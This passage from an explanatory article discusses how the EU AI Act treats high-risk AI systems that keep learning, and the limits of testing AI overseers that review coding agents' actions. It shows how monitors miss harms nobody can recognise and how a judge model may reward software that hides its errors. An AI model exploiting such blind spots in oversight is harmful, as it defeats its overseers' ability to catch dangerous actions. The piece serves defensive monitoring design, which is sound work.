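The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, including many that employers, schools and lenders use to make decisions about people. Two provisions in the text adopted in 2024 deal with systems that keep learning after release. One of them, Article 15(4), requires developers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. An overseer would create such a loop if it learned from complaints about actions it had blocked and nobody looked for actions it should have blocked but didn't.

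Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

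A reviewer of coding agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though an overseer inside a system that sorts job applications might. Even where neither set of rules applies, a developer could adopt a change plan. The imaginary reviewer's plan might let it learn to block new kinds of harmful command if two people verify each example and the update passes tests on held-out cases and cases it previously handled correctly. Any other change, such as a new rule that permits deletions, would need separate approval. Such a plan would be hard to write for an overseer that learns whatever its users teach it, because nobody could predict the changes.

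### Errors that nobody can recognise

The most serious limit on all these checks is that somebody has to know what a correct decision looks like. Suppose one harmful action in ten is of a kind that nobody recognises, such as a flaw in a program that is too subtle for any available expert or AI system to find. The reviewer approves all of these. The developer's tests contain only harms that people can recognise, and the updated reviewer misses 15% of those. Its true miss rate is

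0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 100% = 23.5%.

A larger test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 15% more precisely. Nobody would report these harms or plant them as test cases. Both versions of the reviewer would approve them, so comparing the versions wouldn't reveal them either.

The tests may even have the wrong answer for some of these harms. People scored only 15 of Wahi's 54 collections of code, and an AI model tuned to match their scores scored the other 39. If that model shared the judge's tendency to praise software that hides its errors, the tests would reward that tendency. Wahi acknowledges this weakness and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

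This problem will grow if AI agents do more work that people can't check. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping records of what the overseer approved and re-examining them when a new kind of harm comes to light or better tools become available. They can also limit what an approved action can do, for example by running agents in a sandbox and keeping backups that no agent can delete. A backup protects the company's data even if neither the reviewer nor anyone testing it understood that the command was dangerous.
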